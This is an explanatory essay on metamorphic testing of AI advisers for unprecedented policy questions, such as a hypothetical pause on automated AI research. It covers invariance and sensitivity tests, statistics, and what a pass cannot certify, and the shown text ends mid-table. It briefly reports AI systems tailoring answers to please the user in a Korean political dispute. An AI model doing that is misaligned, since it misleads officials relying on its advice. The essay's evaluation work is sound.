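# What invariance and sensitivity tests cannot certify about AI advice on unprecedented questions

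## AI advice on unprecedented questions and the tests applied to it

Invariance and sensitivity tests check an AI system's answers when nobody has the correct answer to compare them with. A tester asks the system a question, changes the wording or the facts, asks again and compares the two answers. Some changes should leave the answer the same, and others should change it in a direction the tester can predict. Computer scientists proposed the approach in 1998 for testing software. Researchers now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

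This invented example is used throughout. A government is considering an agreement with a rival state under which both would limit automated AI research for six months. Automated AI research means using AI systems to design and train better AI systems. An official describes the proposal to an AI adviser and asks whether to accept. Here, an adviser is any AI system that someone asks what a decision-maker should do or what would follow from a choice. The official mentions that inspectors from each state may visit the other's large data centres, and that the rival's best systems trail the country's own by about three months. The adviser gives a 62% probability that accepting would leave the country better off than refusing. It recommends accepting because its rule is to do so when the probability is above 50%. The official also receives a report showing that the adviser passed its invariance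 and sensitivity tests.

### How officials use AI now

Officials consult chatbots, although most documented cases concern smaller matters than a treaty. ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* claims that senior leaders around the world increasingly use AI for broad strategic decisions, but describes the signs so far as "hints".

The most public example comes from South Korea. In October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung defended his decision to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings by posting a supportive answer from Google's Gemini. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that opposition politicians then posted Gemini answers that they said backed their worries about the agencies' independence. According to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair, the Chosun Ilbo asked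 Gemini whether having the agency heads attend was right, and Gemini replied that in principle they are not among those who attend. Lee said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern. Before he took office, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis.

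Reports from Britain and the United States are mixed, and none of those cited here documents a leader asking AI for a forecast on a choice like the six-month limit. Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice, but Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that his successor and the country's AI minister had not used chatbots for ministerial work. Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that President Trump has said he uses AI but declined to say how, and that one US senator consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work in August 2026, but approval for general office use is little evidence of use in strategy.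 The public record probably understates how often leaders ask for such forecasts, because the reception Lee got gives others a reason to keep these exchanges private.

### What makes a question unprecedented

An *unprecedented question* is one with no past case similar enough for its outcome to show which answer is right. Difficulty alone does not make a question unprecedented. A mathematics problem that no living expert can solve may still have an answer that a proof would settle.

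It is also not enough for the question to be new to the model. John Chen of the University of Arizona, a guest on the ChinaTalk podcast, had language models run civilizations in 500-turn games of the strategy game Civilization V. The games kept producing situations that the models could not have met in their training data, and he thinks this is one reason they played badly. But anyone can check whether a move was good by replaying the position many times and counting the wins, which is impossible for the six-month limit.

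States have limited dangerous technologies before, and nuclear arms treaties are evidence about parts of the question, such as how often rivals cheat and how well inspections work. But they provide almost no evidence about how much six months of automated AI research is worth, or which side would lose more by giving it up, and the adviser's 62% depends heavily on both. How close a precedent must be is a matter of judgement. That judgement is worth making before reading the test report, because where a good precedent exists, comparing the advice with what happened is better evidence than either test. For the six-month limit, that comparison would be possible only after the government had made its choice.

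### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a *test oracle* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. A pocket calculator is an oracle for a program that adds numbers. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and it becomes severe when the tester has no independent source of the right answer or when consulting one is impractical.

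Barr and colleagues observe that when no automated method is available, the last resort is a person who knows what the system ought to do. This often works for language models, though slowly, because somebody can read the article and then the model's summary of it. It fails for the six-month limit. An arms control expert could supply a second forecast of, say, 40%, but the tester would have no way to choose between it and the model's. Experts also make mistakes on easier questions. Florian Brand, a research engineer who spoke on the same podcast as John Chen, says that the specialists who write hard test questions for AI systems are sometimes wrong where the system was right. In mathematics, at least, people can check both sets of working and find the error.

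Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right verdict, to describe how real oracles fall short. D means that the real oracle accepts a behaviour, and G means that the behaviour is correct. The oracle is *sound* if D implies G, so that everything it accepts is correct. It is *complete* if G implies D, so that it accepts everything correct. An oracle can have one property without the other, which matters when interpreting a passing report.

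### Comparing answers with each other

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. A faulty version reports a distance of 34 from c to a, by way of d and b. A person could check this on a small map but not, in practice, on a large one. However, the tester can run the program from a to c, which should also give 34, or from c to b and then from b to a, which should give two distances that add up to 34. These extra runs can expose the fault without the tester knowing the true shortest distance.

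Chen and colleagues note that reversing the route works as a check only if every road is two-way. A tester who overlooked the one-way streets would report a fault where there was none. So the tester can use the method without knowing the right answer, but must already know how right answers relate to one another.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes the same shift for language models, on which Terragni's group has run about 560,000 tests of this type. The tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes systematically, instead of asking what the correct output is. Under some of the input-output relations the group collected, the output should stay the same, as when the tester paraphrases the input. Under others, it should change in a specific way. For example, if a sentence describes an asymmetric relationship between two people and the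 tester swaps their names, the relationship the model reports should reverse.

A failed test is informative even when nobody knows the right answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that each relation is a necessary condition of correctness. A system that violates one therefore has a fault, even if the tester cannot tell which of the two answers is wrong. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, such a test is complete but not sound, because every correct program passes but an incorrect program may pass too. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in an earlier technique, automated program checking, where an output that the checker rejects is definitely wrong but one that it accepts is not guaranteed to be correct.

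### The two tests, and what they can catch

Applying the method to the adviser requires a *stated feature* and an *expected relation*. A stated feature is a fact, such as the right of inspection, that the tester can change because it is written into the question. An expected relation is the tester's statement, made before running any tests, of whether and how the answer should change when the question does.

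In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same. For the six-month limit, she might reorder the paragraphs or replace "limit" with "cap", and the 62% should change by no more than a margin she fixed in advance. In a *sensitivity test*, she changes something that should matter and checks that the answer moves in the expected direction. If she rewrites the proposal so that neither state may inspect the other, the figure should fall, because the rival can break the limit with less risk of discovery. If p(q) is the adviser's probability on question q, the reworded question q′ should give p(q′) ≈ p(q), and the question without inspections, q″, should give p(q″) < p(q). Both are called *perturbation tests*.

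Even the simple relation about inspections rests on a judgement. A government that meant to break the limit itself might be better off without inspectors, just as the reversed route might be longer in a town with one-way streets. Country names raise the same difficulty. When one of ChinaTalk's hosts ran models through an invented Taiwan crisis, a Chinese model predicted an invasion and did not object to it, while the answers from Anthropic's Claude favoured keeping the island independent. Brand suggested removing every mention of real countries and leaders to see whether the reasoning changed. This is an invariance test only if the names should not affect the advice. In the running case, the rival's name implies a record of keeping or breaking agreements, so a careful tester would add that record to the question before removing the name.

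In the Gemini dispute in Seoul, nobody first stated how the answers to the two questions should relate. Lee had asked whether the agency heads could attend, and the newspaper asked whether it was right to have them attend. A system could answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradicting itself. According to 观察者网, critics of the president also pointed out that AI systems tend to tailor their answers to the user. Both explanations fit the published answers, so a reader cannot tell from them how much of the difference came from the wording.

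Invariance tests can catch this second problem, along with any other dependence on details that should not affect the answer, such as phrasing or the order of the facts. Sensitivity tests can catch *recitation*, which means repeating a familiar answer from training text without using the facts of the question. People have written a great deal about arms control, so an adviser could produce 62% by restating the common view that limits with inspections make rivals safer. If it were reciting, the figure would stay at 62% after the tester removed the inspections from the question. Testers need both tests because an adviser that answered 62% to everything would pass every invariance test.

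The tests are meant to find faults that a sensible-looking answer conceals. Chen and colleagues assumed that a program contains errors even when its output appears correct. Their example is a search program with one faulty line. It correctly finds the number 25 in a sorted list of seven numbers, so anyone who checked only that search would have approved the program, but it misses the numbers on either side of 25.

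### What the tests leave to be settled

The adviser's 62% depends on its world model and background assumptions as well as the facts in the question. Its *world model* is its set of working assumptions about what causes what, whether or not it states them. One might be that six months without automated research would delay the rival about as much as it would delay the country itself. A *background assumption* is a belief that the answer depends on but the question does not state, such as the belief that the rival has no hidden data centre where the work could continue. The tester can change the inspection clause because the question states it, but she can change an assumption that nobody has written down only if she thinks to add it.

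Suppose a route program doubles every distance. Every answer it gives is wrong, but it passes both of the checks described earlier, because it gives the same figure in both directions and its two legs add up to its total. Chen and colleagues list a further check that would expose the error. The tester reads the lengths of the first and last roads off a map and adds them to the program's figure for the middle stretch. Because those two lengths come from the map rather than the program, the sum does not match the program's total. Nobody has a comparable independent source for the effects of a six-month limit on automated AI research. The official has the 62% and a passing report that shows something about how the adviser handled the question, but still has to work out what the pass justifies the government in believing about the agreement itself.

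## How to write and run the tests on a piece of strategic advice

Testing the adviser's answer on the six-month limit takes seven steps. The tester fixes the form of the answer, lists the stated features, sorts them into those that should matter and those that should not, and writes down an expected relation for each. Then she generates the variants and checks them, runs every version many times, and compares the results. More than half of this work comes before the adviser answers anything, and mistakes in that part are hard to spot later.

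### Fixing the form of the answer

Advice usually comes as several paragraphs of prose, and two such answers are hard to compare automatically. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports on the roughly 560,000 tests mentioned earlier, many of which compared free-text answers using a similarity score. The software used for the tests, described in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), by default counts a score above 0.8 as the same answer and a score below 0.4 as a different one. Such scores go wrong on simple cases. The researchers traced 31% of the false alarms they examined in question answering to the score's failure to match "unknown" with another reply that meant the same thing. The comparison caused no false alarms in a task where the model had to choose one of three labels.

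The tester should therefore ask for an answer she can compare directly. For the six-month limit, she could ask for the probability that accepting leaves the country better off, followed by "accept" or "refuse". She should record both. The adviser recommends accepting above 50%, so a fall from 90% to 55% would leave the recommendation unchanged, while a fall from 51% to 49% would reverse it.

A fixed form can also exclude the answer the adviser would otherwise give. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 multiple-choice scenarios about nuclear policy. The arms control questions offered a choice between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. An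 adviser asked about the six-month limit might likewise favour accepting it only if inspections begin first. The tester can check for this by asking the question a few times without a fixed form, and can add a third option if the adviser keeps proposing conditions.

A test also needs to account for the order of the options. On the same arms control questions, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever option came second about 65% of the time. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run and counted answers by their meaning, so that a preference for a place in the list wouldn't be mistaken for a policy preference.

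### Sorting the facts and writing down what should happen

The tester lists the features stated in the official's question, including the length of the limit, the right of inspection, the size of the data centres covered, the rival's three-month lag and the names of the two countries. She also lists features of the presentation, such as the order of the paragraphs and any hint of what the official hopes to hear. She then decides which features should affect the answer.

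In some fields, testers can use a published standard to decide which changes to a question should change the advice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, asked models for recommendations on heart disease and used British clinical guidelines to decide which changes to the patient's details should matter. Changing the patient's name should not affect the recommendation, but a cholesterol reading that moves the patient into another risk group should. No guideline exists for an agreement to limit automated AI research, so the tester has to rely on her own judgement and that of experts.

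The tester should write down the expected relations before the first run, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. Suppose the adviser recommended the agreement more strongly when she weakened the inspections. She could accept that answer by recalling that a government planning to cheat prefers weak inspections, unless she had already written that support should fall. She would then have to record a failure or admit that her expectation was wrong. The written plan should also give the margin for each invariance test and the number of runs.

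For the six-month limit, part of the plan might look like this.

| Change to the question | Expected relation for the share of "accept" answers |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the paragraphs | Stays within 10 points |
| Replace the real country names with invented ones | Stays within 10 points |
| Require inspectors to give 30 days' notice, which makes violations harder to detect | Falls |
| Make the rival's lag 12 months instead of three | None, because experts disagree |

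The 10-point margin reflects a judgement about how much variation the official can tolerate. If the share of "accept" answers were close to half, a smaller shift could change the advice she usually gets, so the margin should be narrower.

### Making the variants and checking them

Each variant should change only one thing, which is hard because a small edit can also change the meaning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give the example of a tester who replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the sentence "My car has four wheels". The original sentence implies that the speaker owns a car, but the new one does not, since some four-wheeled vehicles are not cars. A model would therefore be right to change its answer. Similarly, shortening "large data centres" to "data centres" in the question about the six-month limit gives the inspectors access to many more buildings.

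Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by using the laws of logic to rewrite sentences. "Every large data centre is open to inspectors" becomes "No large data centre is closed to inspectors", and the two must be true or false together. This works well for rules and definitions, but less well for the rest of a policy question, where much of the meaning depends on what a phrase suggests to an informed reader.

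Errors of this kind are common enough to distort results. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, models violated the expected relation 18% of the time on average. The researchers then read more than 900 of the violations and judged that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a variant that had changed too much or too little. In one case, a relation about misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which a person might not have understood either.

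Running the test again does not remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times in total. Among the false alarms caused by a bad variant, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults, which makes sense because a bad variant is equally bad on every run. A test that fails on every run may therefore be a reason to reread the question before blaming the adviser.

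In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to generate 5,673 altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems. Automatic checks then tested whether each version kept the original numbers and, for most types of change, the original meaning. They rejected 1,200 versions, about one in five. Language models did some of the checking, and Golsefid acknowledges that they may have made mistakes. Someone testing a single policy question has perhaps a dozen variants, so she can ask two people who know the subject to compare each one with the original and list every difference they see.

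Golsefid also graded the changes from mild to severe, and recorded the severity each version reached rather than the one she had requested. For each type of change, she then found the *collapse point*, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its own baseline. The two stronger models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not collapse at any level of rewording, typing errors or irrelevant facts. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant facts. All four models collapsed at some level when she added instructions that conflicted with the task.

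Her scale mostly measures how much of the text changed, which would not suit a sensitivity test. Changing "may inspect" to "may not inspect" adds only one word but changes most of the agreement's substance. The tester can instead vary the fact in steps, requiring no notice before inspections, then 7, 30 and 90 days. The share of "accept" answers should fall, or at least not rise, at each step. An adviser that reacts to the words "notice period" but ignores the number would pass a single comparison but fail this test.

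Golsefid's results suggest one more variant, in which the question rests on an impossible premise and the correct response is to object. When she asked such questions, three of the four models objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise carried on with the arithmetic. The tester could describe a six-month limit that ends four months after it begins and see whether the adviser notices.

### Repeating each version

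Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. The official's 62% was one of a range of possible answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 65% of arms control questions and 43% of questions about escalating a crisis. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A tester who ran each version once would often see a difference that her change didn't cause.

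Most models have a setting called *temperature* that controls this randomness. Setting it to zero switches the randomness off, but the advice can still depend on which of several equivalent wordings the official types. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) wrote 20 equivalent versions of one prompt and took a single answer to each at temperature zero. For most of the models they compared, the answers differed about as much as repeated answers to one version at a temperature of 0.2.

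It is better to keep the official's settings and vary the wording as well. The tester could write ten rewordings and run each ten times, instead of running one rewording 100 times. Answers to the same rewording tend to resemble one another, so these 100 answers carry less information than 100 independent ones. Jensen and colleagues deal with the same problem by averaging within each scenario first and treating the scenario as the unit of analysis, and the tester can do the same with each rewording.

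Everything else should stay the same between versions, including the adviser's documents and tools. Each run should start a new conversation. Florian Brand pointed out on the ChinaTalk podcast that a model with web access may find different information a week later. The tester can switch off search. If the official relies on it, the tester can instead alternate between versions so that news affects them equally.

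How much repetition matters depends on the purpose of the test. Cho and colleagues found that 62% of their failed tests failed in at least six of ten runs, and concluded that randomness was not a major concern. That conclusion is reasonable for a study that averages over half a million tests. But the other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer, which is a serious problem for someone testing one piece of advice.

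### Comparing the versions

In this hypothetical example, the tester runs three versions of the question 100 times each and counts how often the adviser recommends accepting. The second version replaces the real country names with invented ones, and the third makes violations harder to detect by requiring 30 days' notice.

| Version | "Accept" answers in 100 runs | Difference from the original, in points | 95% interval for the difference |
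|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | | |
| Country names swapped | 76 | −4 | −15.5 to +7.5 |
| Violations harder to detect | 45 | −35 | −47.5 to −22.5 |

The interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of runs of each version, the interval is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For the swapped names, the interval is −4 points plus or minus about 11.5. The formula treats the runs as independent, so the interval would be too narrow if the tester had used ten wordings and ignored which runs shared a wording.

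In the sensitivity test, the whole interval lies well below zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the 35-point fall, which is in the direction the tester wrote down. Her expected relation did not specify a size, and she has no way of knowing whether the fall is too large or too small.

The invariance test is inconclusive, although many testers would record a pass because a difference of four points is within the noise. The interval runs from about −15 to +8, so the data are also compatible with a fall of 15 points, which is outside the margin of 10. To establish invariance within 10 points, the whole interval would have to lie between −10 and +10.

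About 530 runs of each version would shrink the interval to plus or minus five points. If the difference stayed at −4, the interval would run from −9 to +1 and the adviser would pass. If the difference turned out to be −6, the interval would reach −11, and 530 runs would not be enough for a pass.

A tester who counted "no significant difference" as a pass would have an incentive to do fewer runs. With only ten runs of each version, the interval would extend about 36 points on either side, and almost any adviser would pass. Readers of a test report should therefore check the number of runs and the margin before the verdict.

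Recording the probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs the test needs. Suppose the adviser's probabilities average 62% with a standard deviation of 14 points, which would put about 80% of them above the 50% threshold. About 60 runs of each version would then be enough to estimate the difference in average probability to within five points. The average probability measures something different from the share of "accept" answers, but it is probably more useful to an official who wants a forecast.

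If the answers must stay in free text, the tester can use Rauba and colleagues' method, which is a *permutation test*. She collects a set of answers to each version of the question, then measures how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers from the changed version. She then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and repeats the measurement for each split. If the real split produces a larger gap than nearly all the random ones, the change to the question has affected the answers. The method detects a change in the answers but not its direction, so a sensitivity test still needs someone to read them.

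Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question by telling models to act in different roles. They expected medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to leave the answer unchanged and unrelated roles, such as comedian or child, to change it. GPT-4's answer did not change significantly for any of the four medical roles, but it did for two of the four unrelated ones, the exceptions being "child" and "robot from the future". Google's small Gemma 2 model changed its answer significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the unrelated ones. The test cannot show whether the roles without a significant change in GPT-4 had no effect or the researchers took too few samples to detect one.

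The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each has about a 64% chance of at least one. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20. Detecting a real change at this stricter threshold requires more runs.

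### When the expected relation is wrong

The plan for the six-month limit has no expected relation for the length of the country's lead, because two sound arguments point in opposite directions. A country that is 12 months ahead can pause more easily than one that is three months ahead, so a longer lead should make the adviser favor the limit more strongly. But a longer lead also means that the country has more to lose if the rival continues its research in secret.

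The disagreement can depend on the chance of undetected cheating, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country with a three-month lead would lose 10 units of advantage from the pause and a further 20 from any undetected cheating. With a 12-month lead, the two losses would be 4 and 60. If the chance of undetected cheating is 10%, the expected loss from accepting is 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 units with the shorter lead and 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10 with the longer one, so the longer lead favours accepting. If the chance is 30%, the expected losses are 16 and 22, and the longer lead favours refusing. The direction changes at 15%, so two experts who disagree only about the chance of undetected cheating could write opposite expected relations.

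Now suppose the tester had considered only the first argument and written "should rise". The share of "accept" answers falls from 80% to 60%, so she reports a fault. But the adviser may have accounted for cheating, which she forgot. If so, the error is in the test, and changing the adviser to pass it would make the advice worse.

The simplest precaution is to ask several experts, separately and before any runs, which way the answer should move under each relation. Relations on which they agree can serve as tests. For the others, the tester can still run the variants and tell the official how the answer changed, without scoring the change as a pass or a failure. Agreement among experts does not prove them right, but it makes a careless expectation less likely.

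Alternatively, the tester can remove the source of the disagreement by stating in both versions of the question that the chance of undetected cheating is 5%. More experts should then agree that a longer lead favours accepting. But the official's question was harder, because the adviser had to estimate that chance itself.

Published studies contain disputed relations too. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of adding sentences saying that a crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. For three of the eight models, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose significantly, by 4 to 8 points. The researchers call these sentences framing, but a threat to a state's survival is also a fact about its situation, and many strategists would expect it to affect the advice. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the models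 should have responded to the sentences.

Every arms control question in the same study included a local official's opinion, so the researchers could not estimate that opinion's effect. To test for this effect in the question about the six-month limit, the tester would need to run it both with and without a sentence saying that the minister favours the agreement. This invariance test would be useful because advice that follows the asker's opinion is of little use to them.

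### Country names in military crisis simulations

Brand's suggestion to remove real countries and leaders from crisis scenarios has a precedent. In 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues asked five language models to advise an American president in a confrontation with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 free-text answers at a time and scored each pair from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning, and every pair from every model scored at least that. In one pair from GPT-4, both answers recommended involving the United Nations, but the first also recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and holding back further troops, while the second recommended sending automated defence systems and authorising non-lethal force.

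The researchers then replaced the country names with colours. For most of the models, the answers were about as inconsistent as before, and the researchers concluded that bias about particular countries was not causing the inconsistency. This result is limited evidence of invariance, because their score measures how much the answers to one version differ from one another. The score could have stayed the same even if removing the names had moved all 20 answers from restraint towards escalation. To test whether names affect the advice, a tester has to compare answers across the two versions, as in the worked example.

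The 2026 study by Jensen and colleagues does make that comparison, though only with real states. The researchers placed each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the same escalation scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses across the study's four policy areas. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Responses also differed between models. In arms control, the Chinese model GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of responses, while ERNIE, also Chinese, cooperated in 59%.

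Jensen and colleagues do not describe the differences between states as bias. States have different nuclear doctrines, and some threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An adviser that ignored this policy would give worse advice, so it would be wrong to expect identical answers for all nine states.

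For the same reason, when the tester swaps the names in the six-month question, both versions have to include the rival's record on agreements. If she added it only to the second version, she would be changing two things at once. Even then, a real name brings to mind a country's geography, its alliances and the size of its economy, and she cannot write all of that into the question. If the advice changes when the names do, she should consider what else the adviser could have inferred from the names before she reports a prejudice.

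Changing the language avoids most of this difficulty, because a faithful translation doesn't change the facts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two invented nations compete for a resource called "oranium" and only one of them has nuclear weapons. It tested nine models on the same decision after the same history, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Few experts would defend that difference as good strategy. An official who works in two languages could run the same check on the six-month limit.

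Results about particular countries may not carry over from one set of questions to another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States. The two studies used different models, scenarios and measures of aggression, so both findings may be correct. But the official could not use either finding to judge how much the names matter in a question about automated AI research. The tester would have to run the swap on that question.

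## What a pass rules out and what it leaves open

If the adviser passes the whole test plan on the six-month limit, it was probably not reciting an answer, and it did not judge the agreement mainly by the rival's name.

Every test compared one of the adviser's answers with another, and none compared an answer with the true probability. An adviser can therefore pass them even if its answers are all far too high or all far too low.

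### Two advisers that pass every test

Two simplified advisers, A and B, show how far apart passing answers can be. Each works with *log-odds*, which are another way of writing a probability. If p is the probability that accepting leaves the country better off, the log-odds are L = ln[p/(1 − p)]. A probability of 50% becomes zero, higher ones become positive and lower ones negative. Both advisers use the same formula, with invented numbers:

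L = b + 3V + 2R

V is the chance that inspectors would detect a violation, which the question states as 0.7. R is the rival's record of keeping agreements on a scale from 0 to 1, which the question states as 0.5. The constant b stands for a background assumption about what happens to the restricted research. Adviser A assumes the limit would stop most of the risky work, so b = −2. Adviser B assumes most of it would move to places the inspectors can't visit, so b = −5.

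| Version of the question | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Original (V = 0.7, R = 0.5) | 75%, accept | 13%, refuse |
| Country names swapped | 75%, accept | 13%, refuse |
| Violations harder to detect (V = 0.4) | 55%, accept | 6%, refuse |
| Rival has a better record (R = 0.8) | 85%, accept | 21%, refuse |

Both advisers pass every test. Their probabilities stay the same when the names change, fall when detection gets harder, and rise when the rival becomes more trustworthy. Yet they give opposite advice on every version, and nothing in the table helps the official decide between them.

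The algebra explains why. When the tester changes the stated features of a question q to produce q″, the change in an adviser's log-odds is

L(q″) − L(q) = 3(V″ − V) + 2(R″ − R)

and b has cancelled out. Lowering V by 0.3 takes 0.9 off the log-odds of both advisers. The fall is 20 percentage points for A and only 7 for B, but that is because a given change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is already close to zero.

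An official with only one of the advisers would have no warning that the other disagrees. In this formula, the 62% from the running example corresponds to b of about −2.6, and the recommendation becomes "refuse" once b drops below −3.1. An error of half a unit in b could reverse the advice, and the gap between A and B is three units.

The same ambiguity can remain even with much better evidence than the tester has. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in the ordinary population, where 40% of patients do well on the first and 60% on the second. They then consider patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level, and construct two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. Under one model, the treatments would work for 20% and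 80% of the new patients, so the AI would choose the second. Under the other, they would work for 80% and 40%, so it would choose the first.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns that part of its environment will change, but not how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision. Predicting what an AI will choose is different from judging whether the choice is right, but both are difficult because more than one model of the world fits the observed behaviour, and those models have different implications for the new case.

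### Writing the assumption into the question

A tester who sees the problem with b could vary it too. She could add a sentence stating what share of the restricted work would stop rather than move elsewhere, and check that support for the agreement rises with that share.

Suppose both advisers set b = −6 + 5S, where S is the share. When the question does not mention S, A assumes 0.8 and B assumes 0.2, which produces the values of b in the example. When the question states S, both advisers answer 75% at 0.8, 40% at 0.5 and 13% at 0.2, so they pass the new sensitivity test with identical answers. When the tester removes the sentence stating S, A goes back to 75% and B to 13%. The official's question does not contain that sentence, because nobody knows what S is.

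So the test shows how an adviser responds to a stated value, but when the question doesn't state one, the advice depends on the value the adviser assumes. The tester could try to infer that value by finding the S at which the stated and unstated questions get the same answer. This works for A and B because the question leaves out only S. A real question leaves out much more, and many combinations of assumptions would produce the same 75%.

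Even if the official discovered that A assumes 0.8, she would not know whether 0.8 is right. She would still learn from the exercise which assumption to ask people about, because under this formula the advice changes from "refuse" to "accept" at S = 0.58.

The tester also has to think of S. That is fairly easy, since people often object that a regulation will push the activity elsewhere. Other assumptions are harder to think of, because there is no earlier agreement of this kind whose surprises could show her what her list is missing. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit in tests of whether a model has the values its developers intended. Passing establishes good behaviour only on the paths that the testers tried, and explanations that agree on those paths may differ on others.

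### Wrong sizes and missing combinations

An adviser can also pass while misjudging how much the facts the question states matter, because an expected relation usually gives only the direction of change. Adviser C uses L = −0.25 + 0.5V + 2R and, like A, answers 75% on the original question. When V falls to 0.4, C's answer drops to 72% and A's to 55%. Both answers move in the right direction, so both advisers pass if there are enough runs to distinguish C's small drop from noise.

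The difference matters when inspections are very weak. If V were 0.1, A would give 33% and recommend refusing, but C would give 69% and recommend accepting. Testing notice periods of 7, 30 and 90 days would not distinguish A from C, since both answers fall at each step. The tester could require a fall of at least ten points, but experts who agree on the direction may disagree widely about the size.

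The tester changes only one feature at a time, so a pass also doesn't show whether the AI handles combinations of facts correctly. Two facts may matter more together than separately. For example, weak inspections may be tolerable with a reliable rival but disastrous with one that breaks its promises.

Adviser D allows for this by using A's formula but subtracting 20 × (0.7 − V) × (0.5 − R) whenever both features are below their original values. If the tester lowers only V, to 0.5, A and D both answer 62%. If she lowers only R, to 0.3, both answer 67%. When she lowers both, A answers 52% and accepts, while D answers 33% and refuses. At least one of them is wrong about how the two features combine, and the tester could not have discovered this by changing one feature at a time.

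She could test combinations of changes, but ten stated features make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Each combination needs its own runs and its own expected relation, and experts are less likely to agree on what should happen when several facts change at once.

### Errors that the tester and the adviser share

The tester bases her expected relations on what she knows about arms control, and the adviser learned from much of the same literature. If that literature is wrong about something, the tester will probably expect the wrong answer and the adviser will probably give it.

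The inspection clause could be a case of this. Someone who has read about nuclear treaties would expect better inspections to make an agreement more attractive. But inspections under the six-month limit are mutual, so the rival's inspectors would visit the country's own data centres. The country is three months ahead, and if the inspectors could learn enough to close most of that gap, stricter inspections might harm it on balance. The correct answer would then move in the opposite direction from the one the tester wrote down. Her test would fail an adviser that had worked this out and pass one that had absorbed the usual lesson about treaties. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the test would be neither sound nor complete.

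Asking several experts separately does little to test a belief they all took from the same books, and agreement among several AI advisers has a similar weakness.

### How far a pass should move the official

The official can use Bayes' rule to put rough numbers on this. She starts with a probability for each possible kind of adviser, multiplies it by the chance that such an adviser would pass, and divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one. The starting probabilities and pass rates below are invented. A "right" world model here means one accurate enough to give the correct probability for this agreement.

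| Kind of adviser | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Product | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| Right world model | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.42 |
| Wrong world model that tracks the stated features | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.53 |

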